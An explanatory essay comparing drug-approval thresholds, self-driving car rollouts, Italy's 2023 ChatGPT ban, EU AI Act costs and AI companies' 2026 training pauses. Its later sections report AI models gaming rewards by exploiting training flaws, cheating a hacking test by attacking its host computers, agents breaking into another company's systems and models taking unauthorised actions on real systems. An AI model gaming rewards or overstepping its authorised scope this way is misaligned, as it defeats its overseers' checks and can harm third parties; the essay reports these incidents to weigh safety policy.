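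He estimated that by 1970 patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by not buying useless drugs. The net loss was like a 5–10% tax on Americans' spending on medicines.

These figures are in dollars, not lives, and the article leaves out the amendments' effect on drug safety. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman reports that Peltzman separately compared the cost of an occasional thalidomide disaster with the cost of delaying major advances, and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more disasters in return for faster progress. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect.

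The 1973 study's weakest part is that it blames the law for the entire decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Scientists may have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have frightened doctors and companies even without the law, and better safety tests cost more. To separate these causes from the law's effect, they compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was much lighter until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

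Much of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the amendments. But Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the amendments made each new drug about 2.3 times as expensive to develop. They think this is an underestimate, because British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American rules too.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials denied that Americans were missing any valuable drug, and Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one. The pharmacologist William Wardell then published detailed comparisons with Britain, and in 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's claim. Yet the lag had kept at least one harmful drug from Americans as well as good ones. Practolol, a British heart medicine that Peltzman had mentioned at the hearings, later turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew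 it from general use.

Seidman also gives evidence that officials lean towards caution. The FDA's commissioner said in the 1970s that he could find no congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised an approval were too frequent to count. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs, and staff blamed one suspicious official with the power to block them. The defenders' reply assumes that society chose the limit in force, but Congress had not chosen one this strict.

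The lag has since largely disappeared. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that since the 1990s the United States has kept up with or led the major European markets in launching important drugs. A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003.

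Faster review did reduce drug safety. Danzon and Keuffel describe work by Olson, who estimated that the 1992 law led to 61–83% more reported drug reactions that ended in death. But the extra harm offset only 8% of the years of life gained from getting priority drugs sooner, or 11% if 30% of reactions went unreported. This is about as direct a comparison of faster and slower review as exists for drugs, and it favours faster review. But it depends heavily on a separate estimate of how much new priority drugs lengthen lives, and it covers only the time officials spend reviewing a drug, not the much longer time companies spend testing it.

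### How sure a regulator should be

A drug trial can mistakenly make a useless drug look effective (a false positive) or an effective drug look useless. By convention, companies design trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is deadly or mild. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate a separate false-positive rate for each of 25 diseases. The method and figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

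Let *c*₁ be the harm to each patient when the regulator approves a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm to each patient when it rejects a drug that works. If *p* is the probability after the trial that the drug works, the earlier rule for releasing an AI system means approving the drug when

*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Montazerhodjat and Lo measure both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For *c*₂ they use the severity of the disease, which they calculate by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, while prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat, scores 0.05. For *c*₁ they use 0.07 for every disease, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The regulator should therefore approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it is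 at least 9% likely to work, but a drug for prostate cancer only if it is at least 58% likely.

The next step turns this into a pass mark for the trial. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and that those that do all have the same modest effect. Let *n* be the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups, and *d* the average test score of a drug that works, measured in standard errors. In the paper *d* = √(*n*/2) / 8, while a useless drug scores 0 on average. The best pass mark is

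*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁) / *d*.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. The pass mark is lower for more severe diseases. It is about 0.6 for pancreatic cancer and about 2.25 for prostate cancer, compared with the usual 1.96. The method is also used to set the size of the trial, since a larger trial gives a more reliable answer but makes everybody wait longer.

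| Disease | Severity | Lowest acceptable chance that the drug works | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 12.5% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

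The final version of Isakov and colleagues' paper gives similar results, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2.5% convention is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer.

A uniform rule does most of its damage where the need is greatest. If 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for pancreatic cancer were each tested on 1,027 patients per group, a regulator using the conventional 2.5% rate would approve two or three useless drugs and reject about 19 effective ones. At 27.9%, it would approve 28 useless drugs and reject one effective one, and the total harm from wrong decisions would fall by about four-fifths. For prostate cancer, moving from 2.5% to 1.2% reduces the harm by only about a fifth, and the harm per patient at 2.5% is already some 60 times smaller than for pancreatic cancer.

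These results depend on assumptions that a regulator would have good reason to dispute. If half of all candidates work, a pancreatic cancer drug already passes the 9% test before any trial, and the trial only eliminates the worst candidates. If 60% work, the best false-positive rate rises to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. Companies might also respond to a lower pass mark by testing weaker candidates, which would make the 50% assumption too optimistic. A drug with much worse side effects than average needs a much larger *c*₁. If *c*₁ were 0.7 instead of 0.07, the regulator should want roughly a 50% chance that the drug works, even for pancreatic cancer. The analysis also counts only health, so it leaves out the money that patients waste on useless drugs.

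Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, later joined by doctors, companies and policymakers, could estimate the harm of each kind of error, while the FDA keeps the final decision. Defenders of risk management have a similar idea for AI, in which the public says what it values and a formula turns the answer into a limit. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first design method in the draft still controls the false-positive rate.

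### Approving first and checking later

Regulators already accept more uncertainty for serious diseases through accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on an earlier sign that probably predicts this, such as a shrinking tumour. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the published rules for such programmes don't mention a looser false-positive rate. The regulator still requires the usual strength of evidence that the tumour shrank, but accepts more doubt about whether this means a longer life.

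Accelerated approval has a mixed record. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. For 20 of them, a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or better. The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, at least 9 of them without such proof. Companies withdrew 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

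Whether a 43% success rate is good enough depends on the disease. It easily is by the 9% test for pancreatic cancer, even if every unconfirmed drug was useless, which is unlikely. It would be too low for a mild disease. The harder problem is that patients may take an ineffective drug for years before anyone withdraws it, and some may choose it over a treatment that works.

Faster approval can also bring very large gains in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a study of the costs of FDA regulation, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines had been tested in large trials, so the FDA gave up mainly long-term follow-up, when each month of delay was unusually deadly.

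A developer could release an AI model on similar terms, for instance to certain hospitals for a year, with a duty to report what happens to patients. This works only if someone can withdraw the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, users can keep their copies.

### RAND's forecast

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, examines how safe self-driving cars should be before companies sell them. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covers 500 scenarios that differ in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

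Over 15 years, the 10% standard saved more lives than either stricter standard in almost every scenario. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over that period and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years. In the long term, waiting led to about as many deaths as early release in the best case and over half a million more in the worst.

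Most of the several hundred thousand lives saved by an early start would come from cars becoming much more than 10% safer. Road crashes killed 35,200 Americans in 2015, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If cars that were 10% safer drove every mile in the country, they would save about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. RAND argues that cars improve faster once they are on the road, so an early start brings the much safer cars sooner. If companies could learn nearly as much from simulations and from test cars with a human ready to take over, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

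A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a car met the 10% standard. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so a fleet would have to drive more than 20 billion miles before a 10% reduction in deaths could be distinguished from chance. No company can do that before release. Minor crashes are much more common, so a change in their rate could be detected sooner, but a car that has fewer minor crashes won't necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

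### What the cars have done since

RAND's figures are a forecast, but real fleets have now produced some evidence, most of it from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares the taxis' record up to January 2025 with that of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo itself reports that over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, its taxis had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

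The researchers work for Waymo, which also decides where and when its cars drive. Comparing the cars with human drivers is difficult because people don't report every crash and the taxis had covered few motorway miles. Insurance claims are a useful check, since people who lose money have a reason to report it. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. This is still not an independent audit, but the bias would have to be very large to make an increase in injuries look like a reduction of this size.

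127 million miles is too few for a reliable comparison of deaths, because human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance at the national rate. Waymo's record also can't confirm RAND's forecast, because it doesn't show what would have happened if a company had released cars that were only 10% safer. Judging by injuries, Waymo's fleet looks more like one that met the 75% or 90% standard.

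So far the fleet has also prevented few deaths, because it is small. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and the fleet's 127 million miles are about 0.004% of that. If the cars are as safe as they seem, most of the remaining benefit depends on how quickly companies can build them, how quickly regulators allow them in new cities, and whether people will ride in them.

### How one crash ended a service

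On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The regulator said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented the crash by not properly disclosing the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, which had never recovered from the crash. GM cited the time and money the business would need and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause.

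A failure like this can reverse the argument for early release. Suppose that a company can release its cars now or in five years, that each year of use saves the same number of lives, and that a scandal soon after an early release would keep the cars off the road for 20 years. Compared with waiting, early release gains five years of benefits if there is no scandal and loses 15 if there is one, so it is better only if the chance of a scandal is below 5/(5 + 15), or 25%. This assumes that the later release carries no such risk, which favors waiting.

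California suspended Cruise after the crash but let Waymo keep its permits and expand, so passengers could still use driverless cars. A regulator that can tell a safe operator from an unsafe one can preserve much more of the benefit after an accident. To do that, it needs honest reports from companies, and Cruise's conduct after the crash probably hurt the company more than the crash did.

### What carries over to AI

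Some harms from general-purpose AI are common enough to treat the same way. If hospitals use a model in 10 million consultations and it makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000, researchers will have about 1,000 mistakes to study. They can compare the model's record with doctors' records, estimate the harm of withholding it, and set a looser limit on mistakes where patients have no good alternative. For uses like these, requiring near-perfection could lead to many deaths, as it could for cars.

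Deaths from drugs and car crashes can be counted, but a rare catastrophe may not happen for years even if the risk is real, so a few safe years prove little. There is also often no human record to compare a model with. A self-driving car can be 10% safer than the average driver, but there is no equivalent baseline for an AI that might escape its developer's control.

Learning from release also requires that people can recover from the failures. After a car crash that kills or injures a few people, engineers can correct the whole fleet. Thalidomide harmed thousands, but regulators could still take it off the market and change the law. RAND's result is a poor guide to disasters that allow no recovery, for which Shah and colleagues would not wait for a first incident.

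The cases also differ in who bears the risk. In the drug analysis, both errors fall on patients with the same disease, so it makes sense to ask those patients how they would weigh them, and each can refuse the drug. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless taxis, although they benefit if the taxis hit fewer of them than human drivers do. With general-purpose AI, the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk can be almost entirely separate groups. A dying patient may reasonably accept a 28% chance that a useless drug is approved, but that doesn't justify a company exposing strangers to the risk of a biological attack.

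The sliding scale for drugs is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI in practice. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, so it can demand less proof for pancreatic cancer than for prostate cancer. A general-purpose model is released for all its uses at once, and the same release might help a cancer researcher, a student and a criminal. To set different limits for different uses, a developer has to tell those uses apart after release, for example by vetting users. If it can't, the most dangerous use tends to determine the limit for all the others.

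## What happened when AI was banned, regulated or held back

The record of delays to general-purpose AI is much shorter than the record for drugs or cars. Most of the evidence comes from a sudden ban in Italy, late product launches in Europe, and decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to stop or slow some of their own work.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats and personal information. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy from 31 March. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

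Italy's ban on ChatGPT came without warning and applied only there, so economists could estimate its effect by comparing Italians with people who still had access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 programmers in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. It looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

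Releases are rare, so even a large percentage fall involved few programmers. The paper's figures imply that about 23 of the roughly 960 Italian programmers in this group would normally publish a release on a given day, and that the ban kept about 12 of them a day from publishing. Some of those releases were probably only delayed. Broader measures of the same programmers' work showed no clear fall, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

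*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with a larger one. It covers 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on whether Italian programmers produced anything on a given day. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points from a base of 23%, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 4% unlikely. But Italian programmers were about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a bug report or request).

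Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't spot, though they acknowledge that it may just have distracted them. They measured experience by the age of a programmer's GitHub account, which is a rough guide at best.

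*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, and beginners lost the most. It also reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more.

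The two teams may disagree because they measured different periods. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the effect because software projects take weeks. That is plausible, and their estimate is more relevant to a lasting rule. But a longer study leaves more time for other events to affect the result. France, one of only two countries in the comparison, had months of strikes over pensions that spring. If the 6.4% is right, a programmer lost the equivalent of about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

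Many Italians also got around the block. VPNs can hide a user's location, and Google search interest in them, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and 21 points higher on average that week. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the brief fall in releases to the time people spent on these workarounds.

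Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a tool for writing code. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of the programmers in the 2024 study may never have used ChatGPT. All of this makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually losing AI.

### Share prices and analysts

Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, because it could help with many of their employees' tasks. Over the four weeks of the ban, shares in the exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than the comparison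 implied they would.

Less than half of the 9% comes from exposed Italian firms falling behind other Italian firms, which they did by about 4%. The rest comes from exposed firms elsewhere in Europe doing 4.7% better than less exposed ones during the same weeks. The 9% therefore assumes that exposed Italian firms would have shared in the European gains.

Losing ChatGPT for a month can't by itself explain a 9% fall in value. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, a ban that wiped out all its profits for a month should lower its value by only 1/180, or about 0.6%. Investors must have feared longer-lasting harm, or something else must have moved the shares. Bertomeu and colleagues find that exposed firms didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that the ban damaged confidence in their long-term prospects.

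If so, the critics have a point that uncertainty about future rules can do more damage than the rules themselves. But the result could also come from a few large companies, since the calculation weights firms by market value. For example, Italy's information sector includes Telecom Italia, which was weighing rival bids for its network that month. The study tests whether exposed Italian firms always react more strongly to bad national news, and finds that they did no worse than others when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in 2022. This doesn't rule out the effect of bad news about a single large firm.

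The Italian stock market as a whole also did not react significantly. Some firms may have gained while others lost. Small firms did about 7% worse than large ones, and young firms about 7% worse than old ones, again relative to the European comparison. Bertomeu and colleagues think that ChatGPT had been helping small and new firms compete, and that the ban protected their larger rivals.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people who study the same company. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firm. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, also finds that forecasts became less accurate. Software for detecting AI-written text indicates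 that Italian analysts did use AI less, so workarounds hadn't cancelled out the ban. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

### Why one month says little about a lasting rule

People can put off many tasks for a month. A programmer can work on something easier until ChatGPT comes back, and a company won't redesign its business around a ban it expects to end soon. Italian regulators and OpenAI were already discussing remedies in the first week of April, and observers widely expected the service to return.

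A permanent ban could do much more harm than these studies suggest. New workers would never learn to use the tool, and firms that depended on it might move abroad. If the 8.4% fall in the use of new programming languages persisted, the effect on skills would grow. A permanent ban would also block later, improved versions of the tool, whereas Italy's 2023 ban blocked a chatbot that was four months old.

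A permanent rule could also do much less harm, because it need not be a ban. OpenAI met the authority's main demands in four weeks, and Italians then got nearly the same service with more control over their data. In the long run, they lost whatever the age checks took from them, plus any products that companies decided not to offer. The studies don't measure either loss. They mostly show what happens when a regulator switches off a popular product overnight, which is a good argument for giving warning and time to comply.

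The order was also about privacy. An authority trying to limit the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack would have required different changes, and might have blocked the model for much longer if no adequate safeguard existed.

### Late launches in Europe

Several AI products have reached Europeans months after Americans, but many of the best-known delays had little to do with AI safety.

- Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023. Bertomeu and colleagues note that it reached the EU only on 13 July. Google had postponed the launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it lacked information about how the company would protect users' privacy.
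- Meta paused plans for its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' public posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large companies to make their products work with those of rivals. The features arrived about five months after their American launch.

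The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, cannot have directly blocked Bard, because it came into force only in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Companies may still have delayed products because they expected the Act, but privacy and competition law are enough to explain these three cases. Attributing every late European launch to AI safety rules would greatly overstate the effect of those rules.

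A late launch does less harm when people can use a similar product in the meantime. Europeans had ChatGPT while they waited for Bard, so most of them missed only whatever advantages Bard had over it. People who needed a feature that only Bard offered lost more.

### What the AI Act might cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education. A typical system priced at €170,000 would cost about €6,000–7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000–7,500 to check, adding 5–9% to the price.

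The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce European AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, the think tank that had helped produce the Commission's underlying figures, replied that this misused their work. They had estimated costs only for high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5–15% of all AI systems, and only for firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. If the €31 billion covers all AI systems and only a tenth are high-risk, the cost falls to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of work that firms would do anyway.

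The burden on individual firms can differ greatly from the average. The CEPS research estimated that setting up a new quality management system, the internal procedures for keeping a product up to standard, costs €193,000–330,000. A company that sells 100 high-risk systems at €170,000 each can recover the higher figure by adding 2% to its price, while a start-up that sells two would have to add 97%. This is probably a better argument against the law than the €31 billion total, because it shows which firms would drop out. Regulators could reduce the problem with simpler procedures for small firms, but some of the work takes as much effort for two customers as for 100.

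All these figures are forecasts. Nobody will be able to measure the real cost of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems before 2028, because the EU has postponed those duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The first had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. The postponement gives firms more time but penalises those that prepared early.

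Supporters of regulation often say that rules help AI spread because people will use what they trust. Observer compares AI with early business software, which large organisations adopted more confidently once others had tested and hardened it. The argument is reasonable, particularly for hospitals and banks, but Observer gives no figures. Investors' reaction in Italy does not support this argument, since the share prices of exposed firms stayed down after a safer ChatGPT returned in April 2023. However, a month of uncertainty may have outweighed any gain in trust. A better test would compare adoption by similar firms before and after a rule that allowed the product to stay on the market.

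### The companies' own pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training and products. Much of what they held back involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. In every case below, the company made the decision itself.

| What the company did | How long it lasted | Known loss to users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April | About a month | None reported |
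| Anthropic moved staff to security and paused most new product features | April to early summer for most teams | Features arrived later or not at all |
| Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April | No end date announced | No general access to the model |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Astra arrived several weeks late |
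| Anthropic paused higher-risk training tasks after incidents in July | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | None reported |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | No end date announced | No release in October as planned |

OpenAI's summer pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. In August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a different model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that it voluntarily told the White House about the delay. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, shortly before Astra's release.

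Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued during the pause. Users also kept the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so for a few weeks they missed only Astra's improvements over Sol. If Astra saves someone one more hour a week than Sol, that person loses four hours in a four-week delay. But if OpenAI never makes up the two weeks of training, its users will always be two weeks behind where they would have been.

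The new safeguards may slow research more than the pause did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored models use to produce their answers (inference). If a training run's computing were all monitored inference and OpenAI had no spare chips, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks, so each such run would lose as much time as the pause. In practice, the added computing varies widely between runs, and OpenAI can buy more chips, so the delay should be smaller.

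Fortune also cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4–15 million. OpenAI says that tightening security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of the cost of one investigation and the rate for monitoring, but know very little about the value of the research that OpenAI postponed.

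OpenAI's test results give some evidence of what the extra work achieved. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces very hard hacking tasks and can cheat by attacking the computers that run the test. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Many of the improvements also came from work that began before the pause, so the figures don't show how much the two weeks alone contributed.

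Anthropic's record shows that catching a problem early can save a lot of time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed a model learning to get rewards by exploiting flaws in its training process. The company undid three days of training and fixed the tasks responsible. By spring, it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems.

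The security drive that spring affected products more directly, because Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Around the same time, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*, the company said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic doesn't say which features it postponed, or what customers would have done with them. It also had a commercial reason to improve security, since thieves or rivals could steal its models, so it would have done some of this work without any concern for public safety.

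In July and August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Anthropic paused both its higher-risk training and external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company still maintained on 14 August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later, it disclosed that the higher-risk training had stopped for several weeks. Outsiders can't easily notice a partial pause like this, and comparing it with a rival's is even more difficult.

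OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press reported that the company had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Users still had GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much better the new model would have been or how many people its failures might have harmed.

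These cases don't show whether a legal limit would have caused more or less delay, because the companies themselves chose when to stop and when they had done enough. A regulator might have held Astra back longer while checking the evidence, or might have prevented the incident that led to the pause by requiring better monitoring earlier. Self-imposed pauses also depend on the company noticing the problem. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found.

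### The argument over pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that he proposed independent auditors inside AI companies and asked regulators to let the companies coordinate on safety standards. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that AI development needed to slow, but seemed to differ on how.

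David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, replied that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Senator John Cornyn likewise said developers were free to slow down, but warned that their competitors wouldn't. Anthropic's answer is that a company can put safety before speed in its own work, but preventing a race between companies requires coordination that others can verify. Each company might want everyone to slow down but still refuse to do so alone.

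Cornyn's warning weakens another common objection to a pause, that the public would lose the benefits of AI. If rivals would supply what one company withheld, that company's pause would deprive the public of little, though it would also prevent little harm. The public would lose more if every company paused, but the pause could also prevent more harm.

Several critics questioned the companies' motives. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said a few days before Amodei's essay that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia has an interest too, since slower development would probably reduce demand for its chips. Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere called the proposal a cartel. Whatever Amodei's motives, a few large companies that set common standards could choose ones that small rivals can't afford to meet. The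 investor Bill Gurley said the companies shouldn't choose auditors they already know.

Other executives accepted some caution but wanted to protect access to AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and wanted AI's benefits to spread faster across countries and companies. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an industry agreement, but not that every company would or that Meta waited long enough.

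Observer proposes a compromise: companies could continue to develop models freely but would face stricter tests before release, as drug companies do. Because this would limit only deployment, it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's own test.

### China

The Trump administration mainly argues that slowing down would let China take the lead. Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article from The Conversation published in Business Standard, argues that a slower United States would slow China as well. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares China to a water skier towed by an American speedboat. By one estimate, Chinese companies have only about a tenth of America's computing power. They partly make up for this through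 distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

The disagreement can be reduced to one number. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *t* the length of an American pause, and *s* the speed at which China would advance during the pause, as a fraction of its normal speed. The lead afterwards is

*L* − *s* × *t*.

Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead and pauses for a year. If China continued at full speed, it would end up four months ahead. At half speed, the United States would keep a lead of two months, and at a tenth of China's normal speed, almost seven. The United States keeps some lead as long as *s*, China's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed, is below two-thirds.

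None of the participants gives a value for *s*, and it can't be worked out from the estimate that China has a tenth of America's computing power. Progress doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, and Chinese engineers could still improve their methods and, for a while, keep learning from American models that were already public. The Conversation's article acknowledges that Chinese models are not far behind and that China has an advantage in generating electricity. The water-skier argument is therefore plausible, but it doesn't justify confidence that the American lead would survive a long pause.

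China could also agree to slow down. Chinese officials have repeatedly called for more oversight of AI, and China already requires security assessments for some AI services. But Observer notes that China suspects that American calls for a slowdown are an effort to stop it catching up. Amodei's support for limiting exports of advanced chips to China makes that suspicion easier to understand. An agreement would probably need a way for each country to check on the other.

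### Numbers and missing numbers

Few of the claims in this dispute come with figures. There are estimates of China's computing power, the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring, and how often particular models misbehave in tests. The models of optimal delay also require estimates of what would be lost by slowing down and how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. At least in the statements that Huang and Isaac report, Amodei's critics did not estimate how many medicines, jobs or dollars would be lost, and his supporters did not estimate the reduction in risk.

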